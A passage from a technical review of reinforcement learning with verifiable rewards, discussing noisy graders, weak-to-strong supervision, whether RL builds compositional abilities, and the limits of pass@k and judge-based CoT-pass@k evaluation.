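Every factor except $J$ is positive when $p$ lies between 0 and 1. So, as training continues, the probability of a wrong answer falls when $J$ is positive, stays constant when $J$ is zero and rises when $J$ is negative. Rad and colleagues call the change at zero a phase transition.

A smaller $J$ makes training slower. The grader in the example has a $J$ of 0.3, and on an even mix of answers it trains the model about 30% as fast as a perfect verifier would. The slowdown gets worse towards the end if the grader rejects some correct answers, because the error rate then shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the training time. Cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% then multiplies the total training time by ten instead of about three. With a fixed amount of training, the noise therefore lowers accuracy even if it wouldn't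 with unlimited training.

A KL penalty makes the loss permanent. Under the objective from the previous section, perfect rewards multiply the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, but rewards with random errors multiply them by only $e^{J/\beta}$. For $\beta=0.2$ and $J=0.3$, the factor drops from 148 to 4.5, so a model that starts with a 2% success rate ends at about 8% instead of 75%. Rad and colleagues also find that GRPO with a penalty settles at an accuracy that depends on $J$.

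### Experiments with random errors

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They randomly flipped the unit tests' verdicts at rates they chose, and ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time. The accuracies below are for one attempt at each of 594 held-out problems, of which the starting model solved about 12.8%.

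| $J$ | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction changes where the equation predicts, and a slight preference for wrong answers was enough to destroy nearly all of the model's ability. The equation also predicts the right order for the two runs with a $J$ of 0.3. When most answers are wrong, a verifier that never accepts wrong answers gives rewards with a smaller $\sigma$, so the model should start out learning about 2.3 times as fast as in the other run. The fit is rough, though, because the equation predicts that the run with a $J$ of 0.7 would start no faster than the better of these two, but that run gained almost twice as much.

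The experiment was too short, at 1,410 steps, to show whether noisy training reaches the same final accuracy as clean training. No model came close to being more accurate than its grader. In the run with a $J$ of 0.7, at least 80% of the grader's verdicts were right, while the model solved 18.6% of the problems.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model that became more accurate than its grader. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. Each time a problem came up, they inverted every test result for the whole group of answers with a fixed probability. An inversion reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so if it happens 30% of the time, the average advantage is $0.7-0.3=0.4$ times the clean one and keeps the correct sign.

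At that noise level, 70% of the test results were right, yet the model's average score on held-out problems was about 0.87, where 1 means passing every test. Training without noise reached 0.89, and the untrained model scored 0.49. Performance dropped substantially at 40% noise. There were only 90 held-out problems, and some of the gain may come from better formatting, because the noise did not affect the penalty for leaving out the code block. The grader was also unusually favourable, because it was an accurate verifier with random errors added, and averaging could fully recover the correct signal.

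### What the argument assumes

The compounding depends on the grader's errors being independent from one answer to the next. Suppose the grader in the first example always accepts the same 40% of wrong answers and the same 70% of correct ones. After one round, the model gives only answers that the grader accepts, so further rounds leave accuracy at 64%. A wrong answer key causes this kind of error because it rewards the same wrong answer every time.

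Errors that affect every answer to one question can still average out across questions, because all questions share the model's parameters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, even though $J$ was still 0.4. A positive $J$ therefore doesn't guarantee learning in practice.

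The argument also assumes that the error rates stay fixed, but they are averages over the model's current answers, which change during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal sums with a verifier that also accepted near misses. Within about 50 steps, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100%. The verifier was then accepting almost every answer, so $J$ was close to zero and training stalled. The equation still gives the right direction at each moment, but a positive $J$ at the start doesn't guarantee a positive $J$ later. In the first example, progress would stop as soon as the grader accepted 70% of wrong answers.

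Training with a real judge can make a model worse, not just stop it improving. Gupta and Joshi report that in one comparison, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less pushed a model below its starting point, while judges at 92% or more improved it. On an even mix of correct and incorrect answers, an accuracy of 81% means a $J$ of 0.62. The less accurate judges should have improved the model too if their errors had been random and their error rates fixed.

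Finally, the model has to produce correct answers some of the time, for the reasons given in the previous section.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above the starting model's. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof works for any reward of 1 or 0. Success here means acceptance by the verifier, so the theorem applies to false positives as well as correct answers.

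### Copying labels and learning from scores

Supervised training on noisy labels teaches a model to match the distribution of those labels. If 65% of the labels are right and the model learns their distribution perfectly, 65% of its sampled answers will be right. More data of the same quality only makes the match closer. Reinforcement learning with random errors in the reward doesn't stop at that point, because correct answers still receive more reward on average and each update makes them more likely.

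An imitator can be more accurate than its teacher if it gives its most likely answer instead of a random sample. *Transcendence* (2024) proves this for an expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. Suppose the expert picks at random from ten options 60% of the time and otherwise answers correctly. The expert is then right 46% of the time and gives each wrong option 6% of the time. A perfect imitator has the same probabilities. Sampling from it at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises accuracy to 87%. Lower temperatures bring accuracy close to 100%.

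*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the experts' errors be uncorrelated. If this expert gave the same wrong answer every time it erred, that answer would have a probability of 54%, and lowering the temperature would make the imitator less accurate.

Imitation and reinforcement both rely on uncorrelated errors, but imitation uses a fixed set of labels, while reinforcement collects new verdicts on new answers. In the odds example, the model imitates its own accepted answers and keeps improving because each round brings new verdicts. This shows that collecting new verdicts matters more than the training method.

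### When judging is easier than answering

Unlike a label, a score doesn't have to contain the right answer. A proposed integral, for example, can be checked by differentiating it, even when finding it took ingenuity. *RLSR* (2025) describes a test on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. GPT-4o solved 42% of them and a small Qwen model solved 50%. After reinforcement learning with GPT-4o as the judge, the Qwen model averaged 67% on the validation set, and it was still improving when the run ended. The trained model became much better than its judge at solving integrals. It may not have become more accurate than the judge's verdicts, since checking is easier than solving and those verdicts could have been right more than 67% of the time.

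*Mind the Gap* (2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the increase in the average quality of a model's answers when they are reweighted by a verifier's scores. In the odds example, the gap is 14 percentage points in the first round and 4 in the fifth. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one more point, and its remaining errors are likely to be subtle ones that only a very strong verifier would catch.

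On some questions, checking is no easier than answering. To check the date given for an obscure battle, a model needs to know the date or look it up. Small models can also be poor judges of their own reasoning. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters often changed correct solutions into wrong ones when it revised its work. A 4-billion-parameter model taught itself to do better on logic puzzles about two or three people, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth, but without correct labels it couldn't work its way up to puzzles with six to eight. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with a perfect verifier.

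Judging also gets harder as the answers get better. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, a verifier without access to the correct answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. It wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Its $J$ is therefore likely to be smallest on the problems where a strong model has the most to learn.

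### Weak supervisors and strong students

Researchers at OpenAI had studied a supervised version of the question before RLVR became common. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. A second copy of the larger model, trained on correct labels, showed what it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

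$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5. Any value above zero means the student scored higher than its supervisor.

Students from the GPT-4 family almost always became more accurate than the weaker models that supervised them. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between their supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy they reached when trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but more than 40% when the supervisor was close to them in size. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task of a reward model, students usually recovered only about 10%.

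The supervisor's errors weren't random, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. Burns and colleagues suggest that the larger model already knew much of what it needed from pretraining, and that the labels mainly showed it which task to do. Consistent with this, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. But with much weaker supervisors, students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit the errors. The researchers therefore added a training term that strengthens the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When EleutherAI later tested several such methods, only a confidence term like this one showed possible signs of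 consistent improvement.

On this account, the student beats its supervisor by using abilities it already has, which fits the reweighting view of the base model. The advantage can also disappear on data unlike the training data, where *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that students trained in the simple way often did worse than their supervisors.

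Recovery can be much higher on a single dataset. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better methods, using a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat preference task, where two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods. But the agents could check their predictions against the true labels as often as they liked, so they weren't relying on weak supervision alone to choose a method. When the team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the model's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

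Burns and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning step, and follow-ups that include it are still few. Wen and colleagues found in their search that reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed, which they attributed to the models' small size. *SwS* (2025) reports that a Qwen2.5-7B model that had already had some reinforcement learning improved at mathematics after training on new problems, even though the answers came from a generally weaker teacher. One safeguard was a filter based on the model's success rate on each problem. The model rarely made the same mistake as the teacher, so it almost never matched a wrong label, and the filter could remove many of the mislabelled problems.

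*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) measures how reinforcement learning changed a weak model and uses that change to scale a strong model's updates. The rewards come from a verifier, so the weak model's ability doesn't cap the strong model's. The method can therefore show that a student can surpass its teacher, but not that a model can surpass its reward signal.

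A model's training before reinforcement learning seems to matter as much as the quality of the rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compares Qwen and Llama models trained with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards they generated themselves. Models generalized when their training reward rose for a long time before levelling off. Llama models that had failed to generalize did so after more pretraining and fine-tuning on worked reasoning, but fine-tuning on the same prompts without the reasoning didn't help.

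## The case that training builds abilities the base model lacked

The ideal reweighting derived earlier treats each prompt separately, but a real network shares its parameters across prompts. Yuan and colleagues' case for new abilities depends on this sharing. Training on problems the model sometimes solves may improve a step that harder problems also need, and the model may then solve problems on which it never received a reward.

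### How practice on one problem can help with another

The approximation that Nguyen and colleagues used to explain lost coverage also allows for gains. An update on one problem can move the parameters in a direction that also makes a correct answer to another problem more likely, even if the model has never sampled that answer.

These gains can multiply when a problem has several steps. In a hypothetical example, a model applies any single function to text correctly 90% of the time, but passes the result to the next function correctly only 20% of the time. It solves a problem with two nested functions about 16% of the time ($0.9^2\times0.2$), so most groups of 16 samples contain a success. Suppose training on these problems raises the 20% to 80%, and the improvement holds at every depth of nesting.

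| Nested functions | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success before training | 16% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| Success after training | 65% | 47% | 34% | 24% |
| Improvement | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times | 256 times |

With eight functions, the chance of success would rise from about 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 11. In a test with a thousand samples per problem, usually only the trained model would then produce solutions. But a network could instead memorize the trained pairs, in which case training would not help with deeper problems.

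### Composing string functions

To find out which of these happens, Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that transform strings of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent duplicate characters, so it turns "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts each character in angle quotation marks. The model has to predict the output of func_15(func_16("aab")) without running any code.

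In the first stage of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given the code of single functions and predicted their outputs. The researchers kept the correct responses, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so it had to memorize what each function name meant. Training a model only on its own correct samples is called rejection fine-tuning. In the second stage, the code stayed hidden, and reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final output. The researchers split the functions into two sets, using one for the second stage and the other for the test problems.

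| Second stage | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions taught the model to combine functions, but practice with single functions did not, nor did imitating correct solutions to pairs. The gain extended to problems with four functions, where accuracy rose from 1% to about 15%. On problems with five functions, a model trained on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one sample and by about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as the number of samples grew, as it had for Yue and colleagues.

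Reinforcement learning also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the answers to three-function problems. The starting model ignored the nesting entirely in more than half of its answers, often stopping after one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model never did this, and most of its remaining mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly.

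Yuan and colleagues then tested the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks through fine-tuning solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of string functions raised it to 35%, although neither run included Countdown puzzles. A model with the same training on pairs but no Countdown basics failed completely. The model had therefore learned more than memorized answers from the string problems, but this helped only where it already had the component skills.

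The experiment leaves some doubt about where the ability came from. Llama had presumably read a great deal of code with nested function calls during pretraining. Fine-tuning in the first stage then used only single-function problems, which may have taught it to stop after one function. If so, reinforcement learning partly restored a behavior that fine-tuning had suppressed. Park, Kaur and Arora add in *How does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often confuse composition with length generalization, the ability to continue a familiar procedure for longer. Length generalization could partly explain the progress from two functions to four, but it explains the transfer to Countdown less easily.

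### Whether a composition is a new ability

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that lets a model solve problems it previously couldn't by combining abilities it already has. This matches ordinary usage fairly well, since a child who can add and can multiply single digits still has to learn long multiplication.

The definition also makes the disagreement with Yue and colleagues smaller than it first appears. In the invented example, training only shifts probability toward the right choice at each link between functions, which is reweighting at the level of individual steps. But pass@k counts whole solutions, and a small shift at every step can make a very rare solution common. So one can accept that every step was already in the base model and still hold that the trained model has gained an ability, provided that no realistic number of samples from the base model would have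 produced its new solutions.

### A model whose whole training is known

Nobody can search all of Llama's pretraining data for examples of composition. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on data they generated. Their paper gives a fuller account of the experiment reported in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*.

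The model works with an alphabet of 20 letters and a list of rules for replacing one letter with a short string. In one version, "a" can become "qs", "q" can become "nd" and "s" can become "iq". Pretraining consisted of random chains of single replacements in both directions. The later task is to shrink a long string back to one letter, for instance from "ndiq" to "qiq", then "qs", then "a". A correctly formatted answer that ends in the right letter earns a reward of 1, even if the steps in between break the rules.

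Each answer could be at most 256 tokens long, and the researchers sorted problems into five groups by how many individual steps would not fit within that limit, from none to four. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model solved 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0 of the 16 problems in each group, from easiest to hardest. After reinforcement learning on problems from only the first three groups, the model solved problems in both of the hardest groups with 16 attempts. Rejection fine-tuning on the same prompts improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving it.

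To solve the longer problems, the model had to skip steps. It could do this legally, for example by going straight from "qiq" to "a", which merges two rules, or from "ndiq" to "qs", which applies two rules at once. It could also write an illegal shortcut that might still end on the right letter. The researchers checked every step against the grammar. Reinforcement learning first made the model better at single steps. Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about 12,500. By the end, the model had already used most of its merged steps at earlier checkpoints. None of these merged steps had appeared in pretraining as a single move.

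Rejection fine-tuning found legal shortcuts as well, but it produced many more illegal ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by adding up the advantages of all the answers that contain a particular kind of step. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group succeed, and the step occurs in a share $s$ of the successes and a share $f$ of the failures. With GRPO's advantages, the total is

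$$(s-f)\sqrt{n(G-n)}$$

GRPO reinforces a step if it is more common among successes than among failures. Suppose a group of four answers has two successes, and an illegal shortcut appears in one success and both failures. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the shortcut's total advantage is $(0.5-1)\times 2=-1$, so GRPO makes it less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains on both successes in full, including the one with the shortcut. The researchers show that the two methods would push the model in the same direction with unlimited samples and very small updates, so the difference comes from training repeatedly on small groups.

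Pretraining still determined which abilities reinforcement learning could build. When shrinking steps rarely followed one another in the pretraining data, the model never reliably learned to merge them. One control run had about as many shrinking steps in its data as a successful run but fewer in a row, and it did little better than when consecutive steps were rare. The model apparently needed to see shrinking steps in sequence during pretraining before it could learn to merge them.

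The main weakness of the evidence is that the harder problems follow the same rules as the easy ones and count as hard because their step-by-step solutions don't fit in 256 tokens. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of them step by step. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can create shorter procedures, but not that it can enable a model to solve a problem it could not solve at any length.

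The same limitation applies to a follow-up with Qwen3-4B, a much larger pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. Fine-tuning first taught the model to remove one gate at a time. It could then solve 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fitted within the 128-token limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 attempts in four groups of 40, ordered by increasing length. All of these solutions used at least one valid merged step.

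The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the researchers could check whether the model had learned general operations. In the table, $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is true", $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not".

| Merged step | Shown in fine-tuning | Required in reinforcement learning | Circuits where the model used it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
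| $X\oplus(Y\oplus Y)\to X$ | no | yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X\wedge(Y\oplus\neg Y)\to X$ | no | yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X\vee(Y\oplus Y)\to X$ | no | no | 7 of 9 |
| $(X\wedge Y)\vee X\to X$ | no | no | 0 of 11 |

In the first three simplifications, the bracketed part is always true or always false, and removing it leaves $X$. The model extended this idea to a case that training had never required. The fourth works for a different reason, and the model never used it.

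### From 0% to 100% on Manufactoria

The most dramatic result comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which adapted a 2010 computer game called Manufactoria. In the game, robots carry a tape of coloured squares through a factory, which the player must design to accept only robots with the right tape. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. They concentrated on problems in which the factory must accept any tape containing a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red.

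Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, its average success rate is unlikely to be above about 1 in 4,000. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for programs that pass every test, made no progress because a group of attempts that all fail produces no update.

The researchers therefore trained in two stages:

1. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. This distinguishes a program that passes seven tests out of ten from one that passes four, so a group of failures can still produce an update. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, however, and with this reward alone fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passed every test.
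2. The reward switched to 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For about 450 more steps, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1%. It then rose abruptly, and the final model solved all the test problems.

The researchers call this sudden rise grokking, which is when a network generalizes abruptly after a long period without visible progress. The scale of the sampling helps explain the delay. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 programs each, for a total of 768. Even if only 1 program in 10,000 were correct, 450 steps would produce about 35 correct programs, and each would have a large advantage because it was the only correct one in its group.

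The partial reward gave the model information that the final pass/fail reward lacked. With ten tests, a pass/fail reward has two possible values, while the share of tests passed has eleven and can rank failed programs against each other. Both rewards came from the same tests, though, and neither showed the model a correct program, as distillation would have. The result shows that training can take a model past what it could find in 128 attempts, but the pass/fail reward alone could not have done so from the same starting point.

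Partial credit can also reinforce wrong solutions. A factory that rejects every robot, for example, passes every test where rejection is correct. This may partly explain why the first stage stalled and the stricter reward was needed.

Comparing the model's answers before and after training gives some idea of what it learned. When asked to detect the sequence blue, red, red, red, the original model proposed a finite-state machine, a standard design that keeps track of how much of the sequence it has matched. But its program rejected the robot at the first wrong colour, so it could only work on tapes that began with the sequence. It also left out keywords that the language requires. The trained model's program went back to an earlier state after a mismatch and kept looking. The model therefore had the general idea from the start and learned to carry it out correctly in an unfamiliar language.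 Whether that is a new ability again depends on whether one counts ideas or working solutions.

### Easier problems as a way in

Partial rewards don't always get training started. On a harder Manufactoria task, which involves adding colours to the front of the tape, the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed all of them. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) also had no success with more detailed rewards, or with methods that encouraged varied answers, on a graph search problem that their base model never solved. Adding easier examples to the training set worked, without any change to the algorithm. This is good evidence for transfer through shared parameters, because the model began with no reward on the hard problems and eventually solved them.

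The easier problems have to be relevant to the harder ones. Sun and colleagues replaced the first stage of their Manufactoria training with practice on simpler tasks. The model went on to solve nearly all the sequence problems after practising on a task about matching patterns of colours, but its success rate stayed low after a task of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers. Matching a pattern and finding a sequence need much the same kind of program, while comparing numbers needs a different one.

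Skills learned separately can sometimes combine without further training. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects in six types of scene, such as scenes with gravity or a moving container. On scenes that combined two of these types, the share of correct programs rose from almost zero to 60–70%. This seems to contradict the string experiment, where practice on single functions was not enough. The researchers suggest that coding skills are easier to combine because a program can join separate modules, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new line of reasoning.

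### When composition does not appear

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) challenges these results most directly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with eleven numbers written as scrambled symbols. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, and others give the result and ask for the starting number. The researchers fine-tuned one model to work forward through the operations, one to work backward from the end, and one to use either method at random. They then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems.

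| Methods taught in fine-tuning | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods learned to use each where it worked best. Neither of the other two discovered the method it lacked, even though that method would have solved the problems it kept getting wrong. The backward-only model did get much better at the method it had, reaching 96% on the problems suited to that method.

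Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested composition by chaining several problems together, so that the answer to one became part of the next. They applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five problems. The model improved substantially if fine-tuning had included chains of two, but it did not improve if fine-tuning had included only separate problems, even though it could solve each problem on its own. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning extends composition but does not teach it from scratch, which they describe as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

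The two results may conflict largely because the experiments began reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. Yuan and colleagues started with two-part chains, which their model could already solve some of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more parts. If their model almost never solved one, it had almost no successes to learn from, and its failure doesn't show that composition can't be learned. Their model was also much smaller, which is another possible explanation. Applying reinforcement learning to two-part chains first, with no worked examples of chains, would help separate these explanations.

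The choice of training problems may also explain negative results on mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark that shares several researchers with *RL Grokking Recipe*, reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%. The models still mostly failed when a problem needed two of those skills together. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills, and their own model also failed at combinations when it practised only single functions. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* supports their reply with theory and controlled experiments. It recommends fine-tuning on all the basic skills, then reinforcement learning on combinations that fine-tuning did not include.

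Rewarding a model for combining skills does not help when the solution needs an idea that none of the practised skills contain. *OMEGA* found that accuracy on such problems was close to zero in most settings after reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues got the same result with bouncing objects. Their model had learned to simulate six types of scene and to combine them, but it almost never wrote a correct program when special starting conditions made the motion repeat exactly.

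## What the pass@k comparison does and does not show

Both sides of the dispute over the base model usually rely on pass@k, but they disagree about whether a model that succeeds once in several hundred attempts "can" solve the problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ, to make the required success rate explicit. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$. At $k=1$, every threshold counts equally. At $k=1{,}024$, 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.3%, so pass@k mostly counts problems whose success rate is above zero. Pass@1,024 is therefore useful for judging what training might find, but less useful to someone who needs a right answer and can't check 1,024 of them.

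### Lucky guesses

Answers in the AIME, a US school mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. If poor reasoning still narrowed the answer down to 100 plausible numbers, 128 attempts would be enough 72% of the time. Guessing also tends to favour the base model, because its wrong answers are more varied. Wu and colleagues found that training concentrates a model on fewer final answers, and repeating a wrong answer does not improve the chance of hitting the right one.

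*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AIME 2024, a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square, then placed the crossing point on the hyperbola instead of at the origin. These two errors led it to 480, the right answer, so pass@k counts the solution as a success.

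### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-pass@k to exclude such cases. It uses the same formula as pass@k, but a sample counts as correct only if its answer is right and a judge model also approves its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the final answer. The researchers instructed the judge, a small reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to look for calculation, logical and conceptual errors and for missing steps, even when the final answer was right. The judge graded each solution three times, and the researchers reported separate results for requiring at least one approval, a majority, and all three.

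Under ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, as $k$ grew. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern. Under CoT-pass@k, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024.

The lead did not appear on MATH-500 or AMC 2023, where the base model, given enough attempts, produced reasoning that the judge approved for most problems. Training also brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions, perhaps because the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers. For a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, further reinforcement learning on mathematics made no clear difference at large $k$. Wen and colleagues suspect that distillation had already taught the model most of what a reward for right answers could teach it.

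They also explain why such a reward can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and unsound reasoning with probability $\beta$. Checking the answer is then a noisy way to grade the reasoning, with true positive rate $\alpha$ and false positive rate $\beta$. When the difference $\alpha-\beta$, known as Youden's $J$, is positive, GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely on average.

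This improvement stops once all the answers to a problem are correct. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, accuracy on most training problems was close to 100% after 400 steps, but on the median problem the judge approved the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. A group in which every answer is correct produces no update, so the reward could not remove the remaining flaws in the reasoning.

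### How far to trust the judge

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judge by deliberately damaging solutions. They made four altered copies of each of 720 correct solutions by two Qwen3.5 models. The table gives the share that each judge approved by majority vote. The first judge is the one Wen and colleagues used, and the other two are larger.

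| Change to the solution | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| One number changed in the middle | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 87% | about 85% | about 92% |
| Final answer changed | 71% | 18% | 34% |
| Same wrong answer put in throughout | 62% | 25% | 54% |

A wrong number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference to any judge, so $J$ is about zero for that kind of error. The two larger judges noticed a wrong final answer, but were more lenient when the reasoning contained the same wrong number. They seem to check mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agree. The last two rows don't affect CoT-pass@k directly, because an answer key has already removed the wrong answers, but they suggest that the judges check little of the mathematics. *C2-Faith* (Mittal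 and Arike, 2026) found a related weakness in three frontier models, which gave high marks for completeness to reasoning with substantial parts missing.

The judge's mistakes could favour either model. False approvals would tend to hide the gap that Wen and colleagues found. If the base model reaches the right answer ten times by luck, and the judge wrongly approves each flawed solution with probability 0.2, it will approve at least one 89% of the time, and the problem will count as solved. False rejections could create the gap, especially on problems where the base model has only one or two sound solutions and writes them untidily. The researchers manually inspected cases where the base model had right answers but no approved reasoning, and they agreed with the judge's objections. Lucky guesses therefore do account for some of the base model's coverage on AIME, but the size of the gap is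 uncertain.

For newer models, the measure adds little to ordinary pass@k. Taşaltı and colleagues found that requiring approved reasoning lowered pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, but only 4.1 points for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. Newer models' correct answers more often come with reasoning the judges accept, and a problem needs only one approved solution to count as solved. But the judges miss many errors, so their approval doesn't establish that the reasoning is sound.

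### Hand checks and programming

Yue and colleagues also checked reasoning by hand beyond the GSM8K solutions mentioned earlier. For problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time, the table shows how many had at least one valid derivation.

| Test | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

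For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed problems that were easy to guess. They had the base model answer without reasoning and dropped any problem it occasionally got right, which left 18 of the 30. The pass@k curves for the two models looked much the same on this smaller set as on the full one. The base model solved seven of the hardest remaining problems, but the researchers left one of them out of the count because its solution skipped too many steps to judge.

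These checks are strong evidence for GSM8K, but its problems are easy by current standards. Five out of six is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. Readers also have to decide what counts as valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning, one of them for a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model chose a correct method but wrote the sum of the four groups as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracted 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancelled out, so it still reached the correct answer, 73.

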